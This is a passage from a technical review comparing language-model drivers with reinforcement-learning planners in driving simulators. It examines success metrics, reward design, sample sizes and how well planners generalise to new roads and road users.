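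The simulator also makes it easier for slow cars to avoid crashes. Anvar and colleagues show a scene in which the other traffic has pulled far ahead of a slow ego vehicle, leaving it little to hit. A car driving at 20 m/s among faster cars meets fewer of them as the drive goes on. Driving slowly helps much less on a real motorway, where new traffic keeps arriving from behind.

Counting crashes per kilometre partly corrects for this. If the highway drives lasted the default 40 seconds, the RL planner covered about 107 km in 100 drives and Gemma about 83 km. That is one crash every 9.7 km for the RL planner and every 9.2 km for Gemma, so Gemma's small lead disappears. Both distances are slightly too high, because a crash ends a drive early. On highway-fast, the RL planner still crashed about 2.7 times as often per kilometre as Gemma.

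This correction doesn't account for the thinner traffic around a slow car. A script that always chooses "slower" would have been a useful control, since a similar script avoided a collision in 98% of merges in Jia and Li's experiments. Gemma's average speed and lack of lane changes are close to what such a script would produce. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much Gemma's reading of the traffic contributed to its success rate.

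RL planners can also score well just by following slow traffic. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner trained with PPO, a common RL algorithm, in 60-second drives on a three-lane motorway. In light traffic it succeeded in 94 of 100 drives by following the car ahead at 20.0 m/s and almost never changing lanes. The versions trained for medium and heavy traffic succeeded in only 22% and 2% of drives.

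Language models are not always the slowest drivers. *Towards Human-Centric Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared DiLu with two RL planners trained for 100,000 steps. On the motorway, the PPO planner averaged 22.5 m/s, DiLu 23.3 m/s and the deep Q-network 24.5 m/s. The PPO planner stayed behind the slowest car, which gave it the largest safety margin of the three. With either method, how cautiously a planner drives depends heavily on its reward or prompt.

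### What to report besides success

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports an extreme case. One of the driving methods it tested had a collision rate of only 0.063, but travelled an average of 111 m per episode and completed 0.72 routes. The method had learned to avoid collisions by hardly moving, and a success rate based only on collisions would have ranked it near the top.

Distance is therefore the most useful measure to report beside a success rate. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) divides the distance travelled by the number of safety events, so a car that stands still scores poorly. Mean speed or travel time should be reported too, because a slow car can also have few safety events per kilometre. For a merge or a junction, the test should require the car to get through within a time limit.

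Collisions also differ in severity. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), one planner collided at an average of 5.27 m/s, while a version trained by self-play collided at 1.95 m/s. The energy of an impact grows with the square of speed, so the first planner's average collision involved about seven times as much energy. In *DriveVLM-RL*, another method had a collision rate of 0.403 but an average collision speed of only 0.04 km/h, so its collisions were frequent but rarely dangerous.

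The lowest time to collision (TTC) in each drive shows how close a planner came to crashing, provided that researchers include the drives that ended in a crash. They should also consider speed alongside TTC, because a very high TTC may only mean that the car never came near anyone. Shu and colleagues report TTC, distance, speed, acceleration and lane changes as well as the success rate, so they could tell that the PPO planner reached its 94% success rate by passive following.

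### When a language model helps to score the training

Anvar and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the language model helps train a deep Q-network but never drives. During training, the language model receives the ego vehicle's speed and the TTC in its lane before and after each action, and scores the action from 0 to 10. The network learns from this score and the simulator's reward. After training, it drives without the slow language model.

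They combined the simulator's reward $R$ with the score $s$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, in three ways:

$$r_{\text{added}} = R + s, \qquad r_{\text{averaged}} = \frac{R + s}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{centred}} = \text{rescale}(R + s - 0.5)$$

The table gives success rates after 50,000 training steps, with speed scores in parentheses.

| Reward in training | Highway | Highway-fast | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
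| Simulator only | 89% (0.68) | 79% (0.64) | 73% (0.74) |
| Qwen3, added | 91% (0.32) | 89% (0.26) | 90% (0.30) |
| Qwen3, averaged | 57% (0.78) | 57% (0.73) | 54% (0.79) |
| Qwen3, centred | 80% (0.70) | 79% (0.60) | 74% (0.73) |
| Gemma3, added | 95% (0.23) | 91% (0.22) | 91% (0.39) |
| Gemma3, averaged | 99% (0.26) | 96% (0.21) | 98% (0.34) |
| Gemma3, centred | 97% (0.22) | 96% (0.20) | 97% (0.37) |

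Every hybrid trained with Gemma's scores crashed less than the plain RL planner and drove more slowly. In eight of the nine cases, the hybrid also crashed less than Gemma driving alone. In the merge, the agent trained with averaged rewards succeeded in 98% of drives at about 23.4 m/s, while Gemma alone succeeded in 75% at 21.4 m/s. The exception was the hybrid trained with the added reward on highway-fast, which succeeded in 91% of drives, compared with 94% for Gemma. It was the only hybrid whose success rate fell between those of Gemma and the RL planner, although Anvar and colleagues describe the hybrids in general as falling between the two.

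They attribute the differences between the three versions to the way each combines the rewards. But two of the versions are mathematically the same. The sum $R + s - 0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1 gives

$$\frac{(R + s - 0.5) + 0.5}{2} = \frac{R + s}{2}$$

This is exactly the averaged reward. The added reward is twice as large, which can affect how the network learns but doesn't change the best policy. Yet with Qwen's scores, the averaged and centred versions differed by 20 to 23 percentage points on every road after 50,000 steps.

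Unless the code departs from the published formulas, that gap comes from randomness in training or in Qwen's scores. The gap also casts doubt on the main comparison, because Anvar and colleagues trained the plain RL planner with only one random seed. The intervals above cover random variation in the test traffic but not in training. If agents with the same reward can differ by 20 points, a single unlucky training run could explain the RL planner's 15-point deficit on highway-fast.

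Gemma's scores had a more consistent effect, perhaps because they rewarded slow driving so reliably. The prompt can also set the driving style. In *Human-centric Reward Optimization for Reinforcement Learning-based Automated Driving using Large Language Models* (2024), an agent trained with a cautious scorer changed lanes and sped up least, while one trained with an aggressive scorer sped up most. A designer might get much the same result by giving speed less weight in an ordinary reward function, but the Virginia experiment did not include such a planner.

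### Two papers in which the language model wins

Other papers report a much clearer lead for language models. *Hybrid-Driving* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) used GPT-3.5 in highway-env with two aids. Handwritten rules remove unreasonable actions before the model chooses, and a scenario graph estimates the risk of each action.

To build the graph, they drove a car with random decisions and recorded about 100,000 frames for each traffic setting. Each situation has a danger level for four areas around the ego vehicle. An empty area has level −1, and a vehicle with a TTC of 4 s or more has level 0. Below 4 s the level is

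$$L = 4 - \lfloor \text{TTC} \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A car with a TTC of 3.0 s is therefore at level 1, and one at 1.0 s is at level 3. The risk of the whole situation is a weighted sum of the four levels, with weights of 0.3 for the front and rear and 0.2 for each side.

The graph also records which situations followed each action. The risk of action $a$ is the average risk of those situations, weighted by how often each occurred:

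$$\text{risk}(a) = \frac{\sum_j f_{a,j}\,\text{risk}_j}{\sum_j f_{a,j}}$$

Here $f_{a,j}$ is the number of times action $a$ led to situation $j$. If "slower" led to a situation with risk 0.3 in 60 cases and to one with risk 0.9 in 20 cases, the risk of "slower" is 0.45. GPT-3.5 receives such an estimate for every action that passes the rules.

The table shows success over 30 decisions on four lanes at density 2, the only setting in which the RL planner had trained.

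| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 7.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with the scenario graph | 17.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with the rules | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 with both | 80% |
| GRAD (RL) | 69% |

Without the aids, GPT-3.5 crashed far more often than the RL planner. With both aids, it succeeded in 32 of 40 drives (80%, with a 95% interval of 65% to 90%). GRAD's 69% success rate lies inside that interval, so even the full system is not clearly better on this road.

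Wang, Wu and colleagues did not include a version that used the rules and the graph without a language model. A short program that picked the permitted action with the lowest risk might have done as well as GPT-3.5. They also don't report speed, so it is unclear whether the 80% reflects better decisions or slower driving.

The DiLu paper reports the same GRAD result, and Shu and colleagues use it as well, so three apparent wins over RL rest on one set of GRAD results. Wen and colleagues give GRAD's training as 600,000 episodes in their main text but 600,000 action steps in an appendix. Even 600,000 steps, the smaller amount, is 12 times as long as the training in Virginia, so GRAD did not lack training.

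However, GRAD's reward matched the test poorly. GRAD earned 0.2 for every step it survived, plus a speed bonus that rose from 0 at 10 m/s to 0.8 at 32 m/s. It therefore earned about 0.75 per step at 25 m/s and 0.56 at 20 m/s. Driving at the higher speed earned more reward in total as long as crashes shortened its driving time by less than about a quarter. Wen and colleagues judged it only on collisions, and found that it often failed to brake in time.

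Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave their language model even more help in *Autonomous driving decision-making model based on language reasoning and cognitive memory*, published in a Jilin University journal. Llama 2 uses stored cases to choose a lane and whether to speed up or slow down. A conventional path planner then looks for a path that avoids the predicted positions of the other cars. If there is no safe path, the system asks Llama 2 for another decision. In an emergency, the car stays in its lane and brakes hard.

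They ran 100 drives with each method on a four-lane motorway and 100 at a junction without traffic lights.

| | Collisions, motorway | Mean time, motorway | Collisions, junction | Mean time, junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 system | 0 | 26.4 s | 0 | 47.2 s |
| RL planner | 8 | 15.7 s | 9 | 30.5 s |

The differences in collisions are too large to be due to chance. But the RL planner had no safety layer, which Wang, Tan and colleagues themselves give as the reason for its crashes. They don't report how long they trained the planner. They took its method from a 2020 paper on driving at junctions and used it on the motorway as well.

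Without its memory and the component that picks out the relevant nearby cars, the Llama 2 system had six collisions on the motorway, close to the RL planner's eight. The path planner and emergency braking presumably still worked in this version, so the result suggests that memory and attention to the right cars helped the system avoid collisions there.

The Llama 2 system also took 68% longer on the motorway. Wang, Tan and colleagues still rate it best on an overall penalty score that combines traffic flow, time, hard braking and following distance. An extra ten seconds adds only one point, so slow driving has little effect on the score.

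Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. A drive counts as a failure if it takes more than 40 s, yet the average drive at the junction took 47.2 s. On the motorway, the Llama 2 system is listed with a mean speed of 33.8 m/s and the other methods with 25.0 m/s, yet the Llama 2 system took longer than the RL planner to reach the end of the same road. The paper's cost formula gives 33.1 for the RL planner on the motorway, but the paper prints 46.95. The collision counts may still be right, but these errors are a reason to give the paper less weight.

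Designers can give an RL planner rules and a safety check too. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), a deep Q-network earns a reward only while it keeps a safe distance, and a table of safe actions screens each choice. A fair test would compare the language model with a planner like this and give both the same rules and emergency braking. Neither *Hybrid-Driving* nor the Jilin paper includes such a test.

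### What RL does better

The RL planner in Virginia was still improving when training stopped. Between 20,000 and 50,000 steps, its success rate rose from 63% to 89% on the highway, from 64% to 79% on highway-fast and from 62% to 73% in the merge. If Anvar and colleagues had stopped training at 20,000 steps, Gemma would have looked clearly better on the highway, with a success rate of 91% against the planner's 63%.

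The planner also drove more slowly, with its highway speed score falling from 0.83 to 0.68. But the lower speed explains only a small part of the gain, because crashes per kilometre fell by more than two thirds. Longer training taught the planner to avoid conflicts at speeds that neither language model reached.

Fifty thousand steps is a short training run for this field. The experiment in *SARAD*, which also uses a deep Q-network as its baseline, runs for 160,000 episodes of up to 40 seconds each. By contrast, *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* (2024) trained its plain RL baseline for only 500 episodes. That baseline reached its target in 8% of test drives and collided in 26%, so most of its failures were not crashes. Beating a planner trained so briefly shows little about the limits of RL.

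A trained RL planner is also far quicker. In a timing test over one drive, *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* measured 0.01 s per decision for its RL agent and 3.72 s for GPT-4o. At 25 m/s, a car travels 25 cm while the RL agent decides and 93 m while GPT-4o does. This difference doesn't show in highway-env, because the simulated traffic waits while the language model answers. Smaller models and faster hardware reduce the delay, but a network with two small hidden layers will still need much less computation.

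The other practical advantage of a trained deep Q-network is that it always picks the same action given the same four numbers, so an engineer can replay a crash exactly. A language model is nearly this repeatable only at a low temperature setting.

Even if a trained planner drives repeatably, training it again with a new random seed can produce a noticeably different planner. To account for this, *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) trains each of its deep Q-networks three times on highway-fast, with 40,000 steps per run. Three runs are still few, but they would have helped show whether the RL planner's 79% on that road was typical or unlucky.

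## Which copes better with situations it has not met?

Much of the case for language models in unfamiliar traffic rests on one comparison from 2023. Wen and colleagues prepared the language-model driver DiLu and the RL planner GRAD on a four-lane motorway at density 2. DiLu completed 70% of its drives there with 40 memories, and GRAD completed 69% after a reported 600,000 training episodes. They then tested both on five lanes at density 3 without further preparation. DiLu completed 35% of its drives, while GRAD lost 85% of its performance, which leaves it at about 10%.

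A situation can be new because traffic is denser, other road users behave in unfamiliar ways, or the road or simulator is different. Language-model drivers have coped better than narrowly trained RL planners in a few small tests of denser traffic and unfamiliar behaviour. On new roads, the best results come from RL planners trained on enormous amounts of varied simulated driving. The studies of those planners did not include a language-model driver, so how the two would compare is still unknown.

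### Denser traffic

Both planners got much worse on the denser road. If the risk of a crash is the same at each of the 30 decisions, DiLu's risk per decision roughly tripled, from about 1.2% to 3.4%, and GRAD's rose about sixfold, from about 1.2% to 7.3%.

The size of DiLu's advantage is uncertain. Wen and colleagues describe ten test scenarios per setting, which can't produce DiLu's reported success rate of 35%. That rate requires at least 20 drives. With 20 each, DiLu would have completed seven and GRAD two, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in eight.

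Dense traffic is also harder, whether or not a planner has encountered it before. To measure the effect of novelty fairly, Wen and colleagues would have had to compare GRAD with a second copy trained at density 3, but they did not train one. Shu and colleagues' PPO planner succeeded in only 2% of drives in heavy traffic despite being trained for it, so GRAD might have failed often in dense traffic even with such training. In *XMind*, GPT-6 Astra did only slightly better in dense traffic with memories from matching traffic than with unmatched ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

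Wen and colleagues conclude that the RL method overfits its training environment. They tested only one RL baseline, GRAD, so the cause could equally be its reward, which strongly favoured speed. At higher densities in highway-env, cars are slower and gaps are smaller, so a speed that earned a high reward during GRAD's training could be far too fast in the new setting. DiLu's prompt included an instruction to drive safely and avoid collisions, which applies at any density.

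### Pedestrians who do something new

Baimbetova, Yonekura and colleagues (2026) at the University of Osaka tested how a language model handles unfamiliar behaviour in *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*. They used SUMO, a traffic simulator, to model a three-lane city road with people crossing it. The language model received a written description of the scene and chose among five actions similar to those in highway-env. A run was successful if the vehicle completed it without a collision.

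Neither kind of planner was prepared for pedestrians in the first test. Without memory, Gemma3-27B, an open Google model, succeeded in 68% of runs, compared with 17.7% for a deep Q-network and 42.8% for an RL planner that uses randomised prior functions. The original design of the latter uses several networks to estimate the value of each action, and falls back on a cautious action when they disagree strongly. Its higher score than the deep Q-network suggests that an RL planner copes better if it can recognise an unfamiliar situation.

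The researchers warn that this was not a comparison "on equal footing". They trained both RL planners only on encounters between vehicles, to test a claim that such planners also work in new kinds of interaction. Gemma's training text contains a great deal about pedestrians, so people crossing the road were new only to the RL planners. The RL planners failed partly because they stopped too early. They also kept about 5 m to the side of pedestrians, while Gemma kept 3.3 m. Baimbetova and colleagues don't report how many failures were collisions, so the success rates don't show which planner was safer.

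The next two tests are fairer because the RL planner was trained with pedestrians. Baimbetova and colleagues trained a deep Q-network for 200,000 steps on a single crossing pedestrian and gave three small language models memories of the same task. They then tested all four with three pedestrians, using 50 runs per condition.

| | One pedestrian, no memory | One pedestrian, with memory | Three pedestrians, with memory |
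|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 72% | 96% | 88% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 76% | 68% | 68% |
| Deep Q-network (uses no memory) | 82% | – | 92% |

On the familiar task, the RL planner did better than every language model without memory and worse than two of the three with memory. Gemma with memory had the best result, beating the RL planner by 96% to 82%. A lead that large would arise by chance about one time in 20 for a single model, and more often for the best of three. When the number of pedestrians rose, the RL planner had the highest success rate and did not get measurably worse, whereas GRAD got worse when its traffic became denser.

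Baimbetova and colleagues argue that the RL planner succeeded only by passing dangerously close. With three pedestrians, its smallest sideways distance averaged 3 cm, compared with 1.46 m for Gemma. But sideways distance falls to zero whenever a pedestrian crosses in front of a car, even if the car is well back. The closest distance in any direction averaged 2.59 m for the RL planner and 3.01 m for Gemma, a much smaller difference. Gemma's lowest time to collision averaged 0.35 s, which is also a small safety margin.

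In the last test, Baimbetova and colleagues gave Gemma3-1B only memories of pedestrians who turn back halfway across the road. It succeeded in 94% of runs with such pedestrians, 82% of those with pedestrians who hesitate, and 90% of those with people crossing from both sides. They conclude that the memories contain principles that apply to other kinds of behaviour.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows, because the two new behaviours were not run without memory or with an RL planner. Each memory also describes a single moment in five numbers: the distances ahead and to the side, the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and the time to collision. Since it leaves out what the pedestrian did earlier, someone who hesitates can look exactly like someone about to turn back. The individual moments may therefore have been familiar even though the behaviour as a whole was new. Runs averaged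 about 3.2 s in all three cases, so the car may have driven much the same way whatever the pedestrian did.

### Common sense or caution?

The usual explanation for such results is that a language model can apply common sense where a trained planner has no experience. If so, a larger model should do better, since it generally knows more. Without memory, however, Gemma3-27B succeeded in 68% of its pedestrian runs and Gemma3-1B in 72%. Baimbetova and colleagues label the 27B test "unseen" and the 1B test "seen", but that distinction doesn't apply to a model without memory. Unless the scenes differed in some other way, the larger model's extra knowledge did not help.

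GPT-3.5's common sense was not enough in highway-env either, since it completed none of its drives without stored worked examples. Its performance on the denser road therefore depended on combining the model with 40 of these examples, though a general tendency to slow down may also have helped.

A script that always chooses "slower" would help separate these explanations. In Jia and Li's merges, such a script avoided a collision in 98% of drives. If it completed 60% of drives on DiLu's original road and 40% on the denser one, DiLu's 35% would be no evidence of common sense, because a program that ignores the traffic would have coped better. If it completed only 10% on the denser road, DiLu's reading of the situation would deserve much more credit. Researchers would also have to compare the distance covered, but Wen and colleagues report neither speed nor distance for this test.

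*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tested how realistically its RL planner drives in recorded Waymo scenes, and compared it with a baseline in which every road user stands still. The ego vehicle was in a collision in 0.21% of cases with both, and some scenes begin with road users already overlapping. The planner was clearly better only on the overall realism score, at 0.62 compared with 0.50.

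In busy streets, however, a cautious driver can do worse than a normal one. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a single RL network with an adjustable driving style. They tested aggressive, normal and cautious settings in 1,000 especially interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings. The aggressive driver collided most often, but the cautious driver collided slightly more often than the normal one and reached its destination least often. They think hesitation in dense traffic can provoke dangerous encounters. An "always slower" script might therefore do much worse in a city than on highway-env's motorway, and a language model that matched the normal driver in these city scenes would be doing more than just driving cautiously.

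### Practice on a very large scale

The strongest defence of reinforcement learning is that GRAD and the Osaka planners had too little varied training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their planner by self-play, in which one network controls every simulated road user and learns from all of them, so the traffic improves as the network does. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each.

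A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It takes a trillion steps, about 20 million times as many as the RL planner took in the Virginia experiment. At the reported rate of less than $5 per million km, the run costs under $8,000.

Much of the variety comes from giving each driver different priorities. A collision, for example, earns the reward

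$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,|v|)$$

where $v$ is the driver's speed in m/s and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, a crash costs the most careful driver 4 points and the most careless driver 1 point. The weights for comfort, keeping to the lane and obeying traffic lights vary too. The network knows the priorities of the vehicle it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to learn to deal with drivers whose motives it can't see. In addition, up to 5% of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

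Some skills appear only after a lot of this practice. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After a billion steps, the vehicles avoided one another, but only those on the right got through. Vehicles in the far lane merged occasionally after 10 billion steps and reliably after 100 billion. When road closures forced three streams of traffic into one without traffic lights, the vehicles needed a trillion steps to succeed reliably. The RL planners that were compared with language models had far less training than the vehicles had at any of these stages.

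### New roads and new simulators

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the planner on three benchmarks without training it on data from any of them. nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic, while CARLA has longer routes through artificial towns. The table also includes a smaller planner from *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), which was trained in a similar way on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu.

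| Test | Gigaflow planner | Best earlier system | Tartu planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, overall score | 93.8 | 92.2 | – |
| CARLA test routes, driving score | 93 | 90 | 29 |
| CARLA LAV routes, driving score | 99 | 94 | 17 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, driving score | 92 | 83 | 23 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% | 2.20% |

The Gigaflow planner beat all the earlier systems, which is impressive for a single planner because each of them was trained or tuned for one benchmark. A deep Q-network built for Waymax collided in 6.5% of scenes, about 15 times as often as the Gigaflow planner. Reinforcement learning therefore does not inherently generalise poorly.

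The Gigaflow planner had trained on 128 distorted versions of eight CARLA maps, so CARLA's roads were not entirely new to it. The maps in nuPlan and Waymax were new. nuPlan includes Singapore, where people drive on the left, but the planner may have practised driving on the left because the distortions included mirror images. *TerraZero* (2026) also reports that planners trained by self-play, without human examples, transfer to new cities and to left-hand traffic.

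The nuPlan result is less useful as evidence about conflicts. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that a simple rule-based planner, which follows its lane and checks for collisions, scores 92.1 on nuPlan but only 41.7 on interPlan, a version with unusual situations designed by hand. Their own self-play planner scored much lower than the rule-based one on nuPlan, at 67.2, but about the same on interPlan, at 42.1.

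The Tartu results show that skill learned through self-play does not automatically transfer to new roads. Sisask and colleagues trained their planner on only 57 years of simulated driving, with a network about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. In CARLA, it collided with other vehicles about as rarely as the Gigaflow planner, but it scored low, mostly because it ran red lights, ignored stop signs and left the planned route.

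Most of the red-light violations came from a difference between simulators. The Tartu simulator penalises a vehicle that touches the stop line while the light is red, but CARLA also penalises one that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes. In 16% of the violations that Sisask and colleagues examined, the planner exploited the fact that the stop line covered only its own lane and drove around it through the oncoming lane. A language model that has information about what a red light is for might not make this mistake, but Sisask and colleagues didn't test one.

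A new simulator can also change how a car responds to commands. Early versions of the Tartu planner made almost no progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Sisask and colleagues solved this by randomly strengthening or weakening the steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training. The planner received no information about these changes, so it could not rely on one exact response.

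Practice on the new map is another remedy. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) gives an example of a policy moved from Singapore to Boston. Without adaptation, one vehicle travelling at about 10 m/s hit the back of another travelling at about 6 m/s, and a second collision followed when another vehicle failed to yield. After self-play on the Boston map, all six controlled vehicles reached their destinations. This is only one scene, and after the self-play Boston was no longer entirely new to the policy.

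The evidence for language-model drivers on new roads is much weaker. In the Virginia experiment, the merge was new to the RL planner and both language models, and the RL planner did about as well as Gemma, the better language model. DiLu could use memories from real traffic when driving in a simulator, but that is a much smaller change than driving in a new city.

### Drivers who behave differently from the training traffic

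A planner trained by self-play can learn to depend on other drivers behaving as it does. Distelzweig and colleagues trained planners for 100 billion steps with either a simple or a more detailed reward, without varying the drivers' priorities. The planner with the simple reward almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself. It caused at least ten times as many collisions among vehicles that followed a standard car-following formula, and longer training did not steadily reduce that number. The gap was even larger for the planner with the detailed reward.

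Distelzweig and colleagues also scored planners from 0 to 100, giving zero to any run in which the planner caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its destination. On the interactive scenes, the simple self-play planner scored 59.5 among copies of itself, 46.7 among vehicles using the car-following formula and 38.8 among recorded human drivers. Recorded drivers can't react to the planner's vehicle, which probably explains part of the drop from 46.7 to 38.8. Despite its overfitting, the self-play planner scored higher than the rule-based planner in every kind of traffic.

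Training with varied priorities, as in Gigaflow, may reduce this dependence, but Distelzweig and colleagues did not test the Gigaflow planner. Sisask and colleagues did vary the priorities, and their planner still learned its own conventions. In 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one joining from a side road, there were no collisions, but the vehicle on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the line that marks who must yield changed the outcome in only one encounter. Two copies of this planner can agree that the vehicle on the main road should give way, but a human driver on the side road would expect to yield.

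The planner was also inconsistent with pedestrians. When someone was waiting at a crossing, it stopped in 39% of cases. When someone was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, passed behind them in 71% and drove in front of them in 15%. Its reward did not cover giving way to pedestrians. A language model's training text does contain rules on giving way, but having them there doesn't guarantee good timing, as Gemini's collisions in the Delft merges showed.

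Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that an RL planner can learn some human customs from very little data. They first trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then ran 20 billion steps of self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitator:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

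The first term is the usual loss for the RL algorithm PPO. In the second, $\tau$ and $\pi$ are the imitator's and the planner's probabilities for each action, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much they differ, averaged over the situations the planner meets. The weight $\lambda$ sets how closely the planner must follow the imitator.

On 10,000 new scenes with recorded human traffic, this reduced the share of scenes in which the planner caused a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. With three hours of human data, the share was 0.6%, and far fewer of the remaining collisions were severe. But with 30 minutes of data, the planner left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%, which cancels more than half of the gain.

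Caution may explain part of this improvement too. The planner with human data took 6.4 s on average to finish, while the one without took 3.8 s. Cornelisse and colleagues found that the slower planner also kept longer gaps and yielded more at junctions, so it was probably doing more than driving slowly. On the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, planners trained with human data still caused a collision in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. In some of these scenes, a recorded driver cut in so abruptly that the planner could hardly have avoided a collision.

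## What changes when the model drives from camera images?

Most of the planners described so far received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly from a simulator. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has to work them out from camera images. It uses these images and text to produce a path for the next few seconds, often with a written explanation. Some designers now finish training VLAs with reinforcement learning, so language-model drivers and RL planners are less distinct than they were in highway-env.

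### From images to a path

NVIDIA presents one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). In the main experiments, it received images from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and a record of the car's recent motion. Engineers can add a route signal, such as a command to turn left.

An image encoder first converts each image into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, one for each 28-by-28-pixel square. The system's language model, Cosmos-Reason, processes these tokens together with the motion record and any text. It then writes an explanation of about 40 tokens, for example that the car is moving slightly to the right to avoid construction barriers.

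A smaller network then produces the plan, a list of 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, with one pair for each tenth of a second. It starts from random numbers and improves the whole list in a few steps, a method called flow matching:

$$\mathbf{a}_{t+\delta} = \mathbf{a}_t + \delta\,\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{a}_t,\, o,\, \text{reasoning})$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list at stage $t$, which runs from 0 to 1, and $o$ is the images and the motion record. The network's output $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction in which to change the list. With a step size $\delta$ of 0.2, the plan is ready after five steps.

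Simple equations of motion turn the list into a path. In each tenth of a second, an acceleration $a$ changes the speed by $0.1a$, and a curvature $\kappa$ turns the car by about $0.1\,\kappa v$ radians at speed $v$. At 10 m/s, a curvature of 0.02 per metre (a bend with a radius of 50 m) turns the car by about 1.1° per step.

This gives much finer control than highway-env's five meta-actions, because the model can plan exactly how hard to brake.

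The whole cycle took 99 ms on one NVIDIA RTX 6000 Pro graphics card, including 70 ms for the explanation. At 25 m/s, a car travels about 2.5 m in 99 ms, compared with 93 m in the time GPT-4o took to make one decision in the timing test described earlier.

But having only two forward-facing cameras is a handicap in many conflicts. If a car is coming up fast from behind in the left lane, as in the look-alike merges discussed earlier, neither camera shows it. The model would have to change lanes with no information about that car.

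### Imitation first, then reward

Alpamayo-R1 learns to drive mainly by imitating recorded drivers. NVIDIA had 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, and added explanations of the driver's decision to 700,000 short clips. The explanations can include only causes that were visible in the two seconds before the decision, so drivers aren't described as reacting to something they hadn't yet seen.

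NVIDIA tested whether the explanations improved the driving by running the model closed-loop in 75 difficult 20-second scenes rebuilt from recordings. The model trained with explanations left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for a version that produced only a path. Close encounters fell from 4% of scenes to 3%, which *Alpamayo-R1* presents as a 25% reduction, but the difference is less than one scene in 75, and the stated uncertainties are 2 and 3 points. The other road users followed their recorded paths and couldn't react. The test therefore provides some evidence that explanations help a car stay on the road, but almost none that they help in conflicts.

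Reinforcement learning comes last. For the same scene, the model produces several answers, each with an explanation and a path, and every answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm, called GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$ and gives the answer a weight:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\beta A_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta A_j}}$$

Training then makes answers with a high weight more likely. If three answers earn 4, 3 and 2 and $\beta$ is 1, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A penalty keeps the model close to its imitation-trained version.

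The reward has three parts:

- **Reasoning.** Another language model compares the explanation with the labelled one and gives it a grade from 0 to 5.
- **Consistency.** A program checks whether the planned acceleration and steering match the explanation, and awards 1 if they do and 0 if they don't.
- **Path quality.** A formula scores the path for its distance from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerkiness.

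The third part is

$$r_{\text{traj}} = \lambda_1 \lVert x_{\text{pred}} - x_{\text{expert}} \rVert^2 + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{I}[\text{collision}] + \lambda_3\, J$$

where $x_{\text{pred}}$ and $x_{\text{expert}}$ are the model's path and the human's, $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the path leads to a collision and 0 otherwise, and $J$ measures jerk. All three terms grow as the path gets worse, so the weights $\lambda$ have to be negative for this to work as a reward.

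| Training | Average distance from the human's path | Reasoning grade | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| plus reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| plus reward for reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| plus all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

With all three rewards, close encounters fell by almost half, and most of the drop came with the reward for a safe path. This is the most relevant gain for conflicts, but NVIDIA measured it on a small, half-billion-parameter version of the model and doesn't report how much the results varied between training runs. The test also appears to be open loop, comparing each planned path with recorded traffic. The rise in the reasoning grade is less informative, because the same kind of grader scored the explanations in training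 and in the test.

Self-play planners such as Gigaflow's kept driving after each decision, so their training included other vehicles' responses. Alpamayo-R1's reinforcement-learning reward instead scores a single plan of about six seconds against a recorded scene, partly by how closely the plan follows what a human did. The model can learn that a path would have hit a recorded car, but it gets no practice with a driver who speeds up to close the gap.

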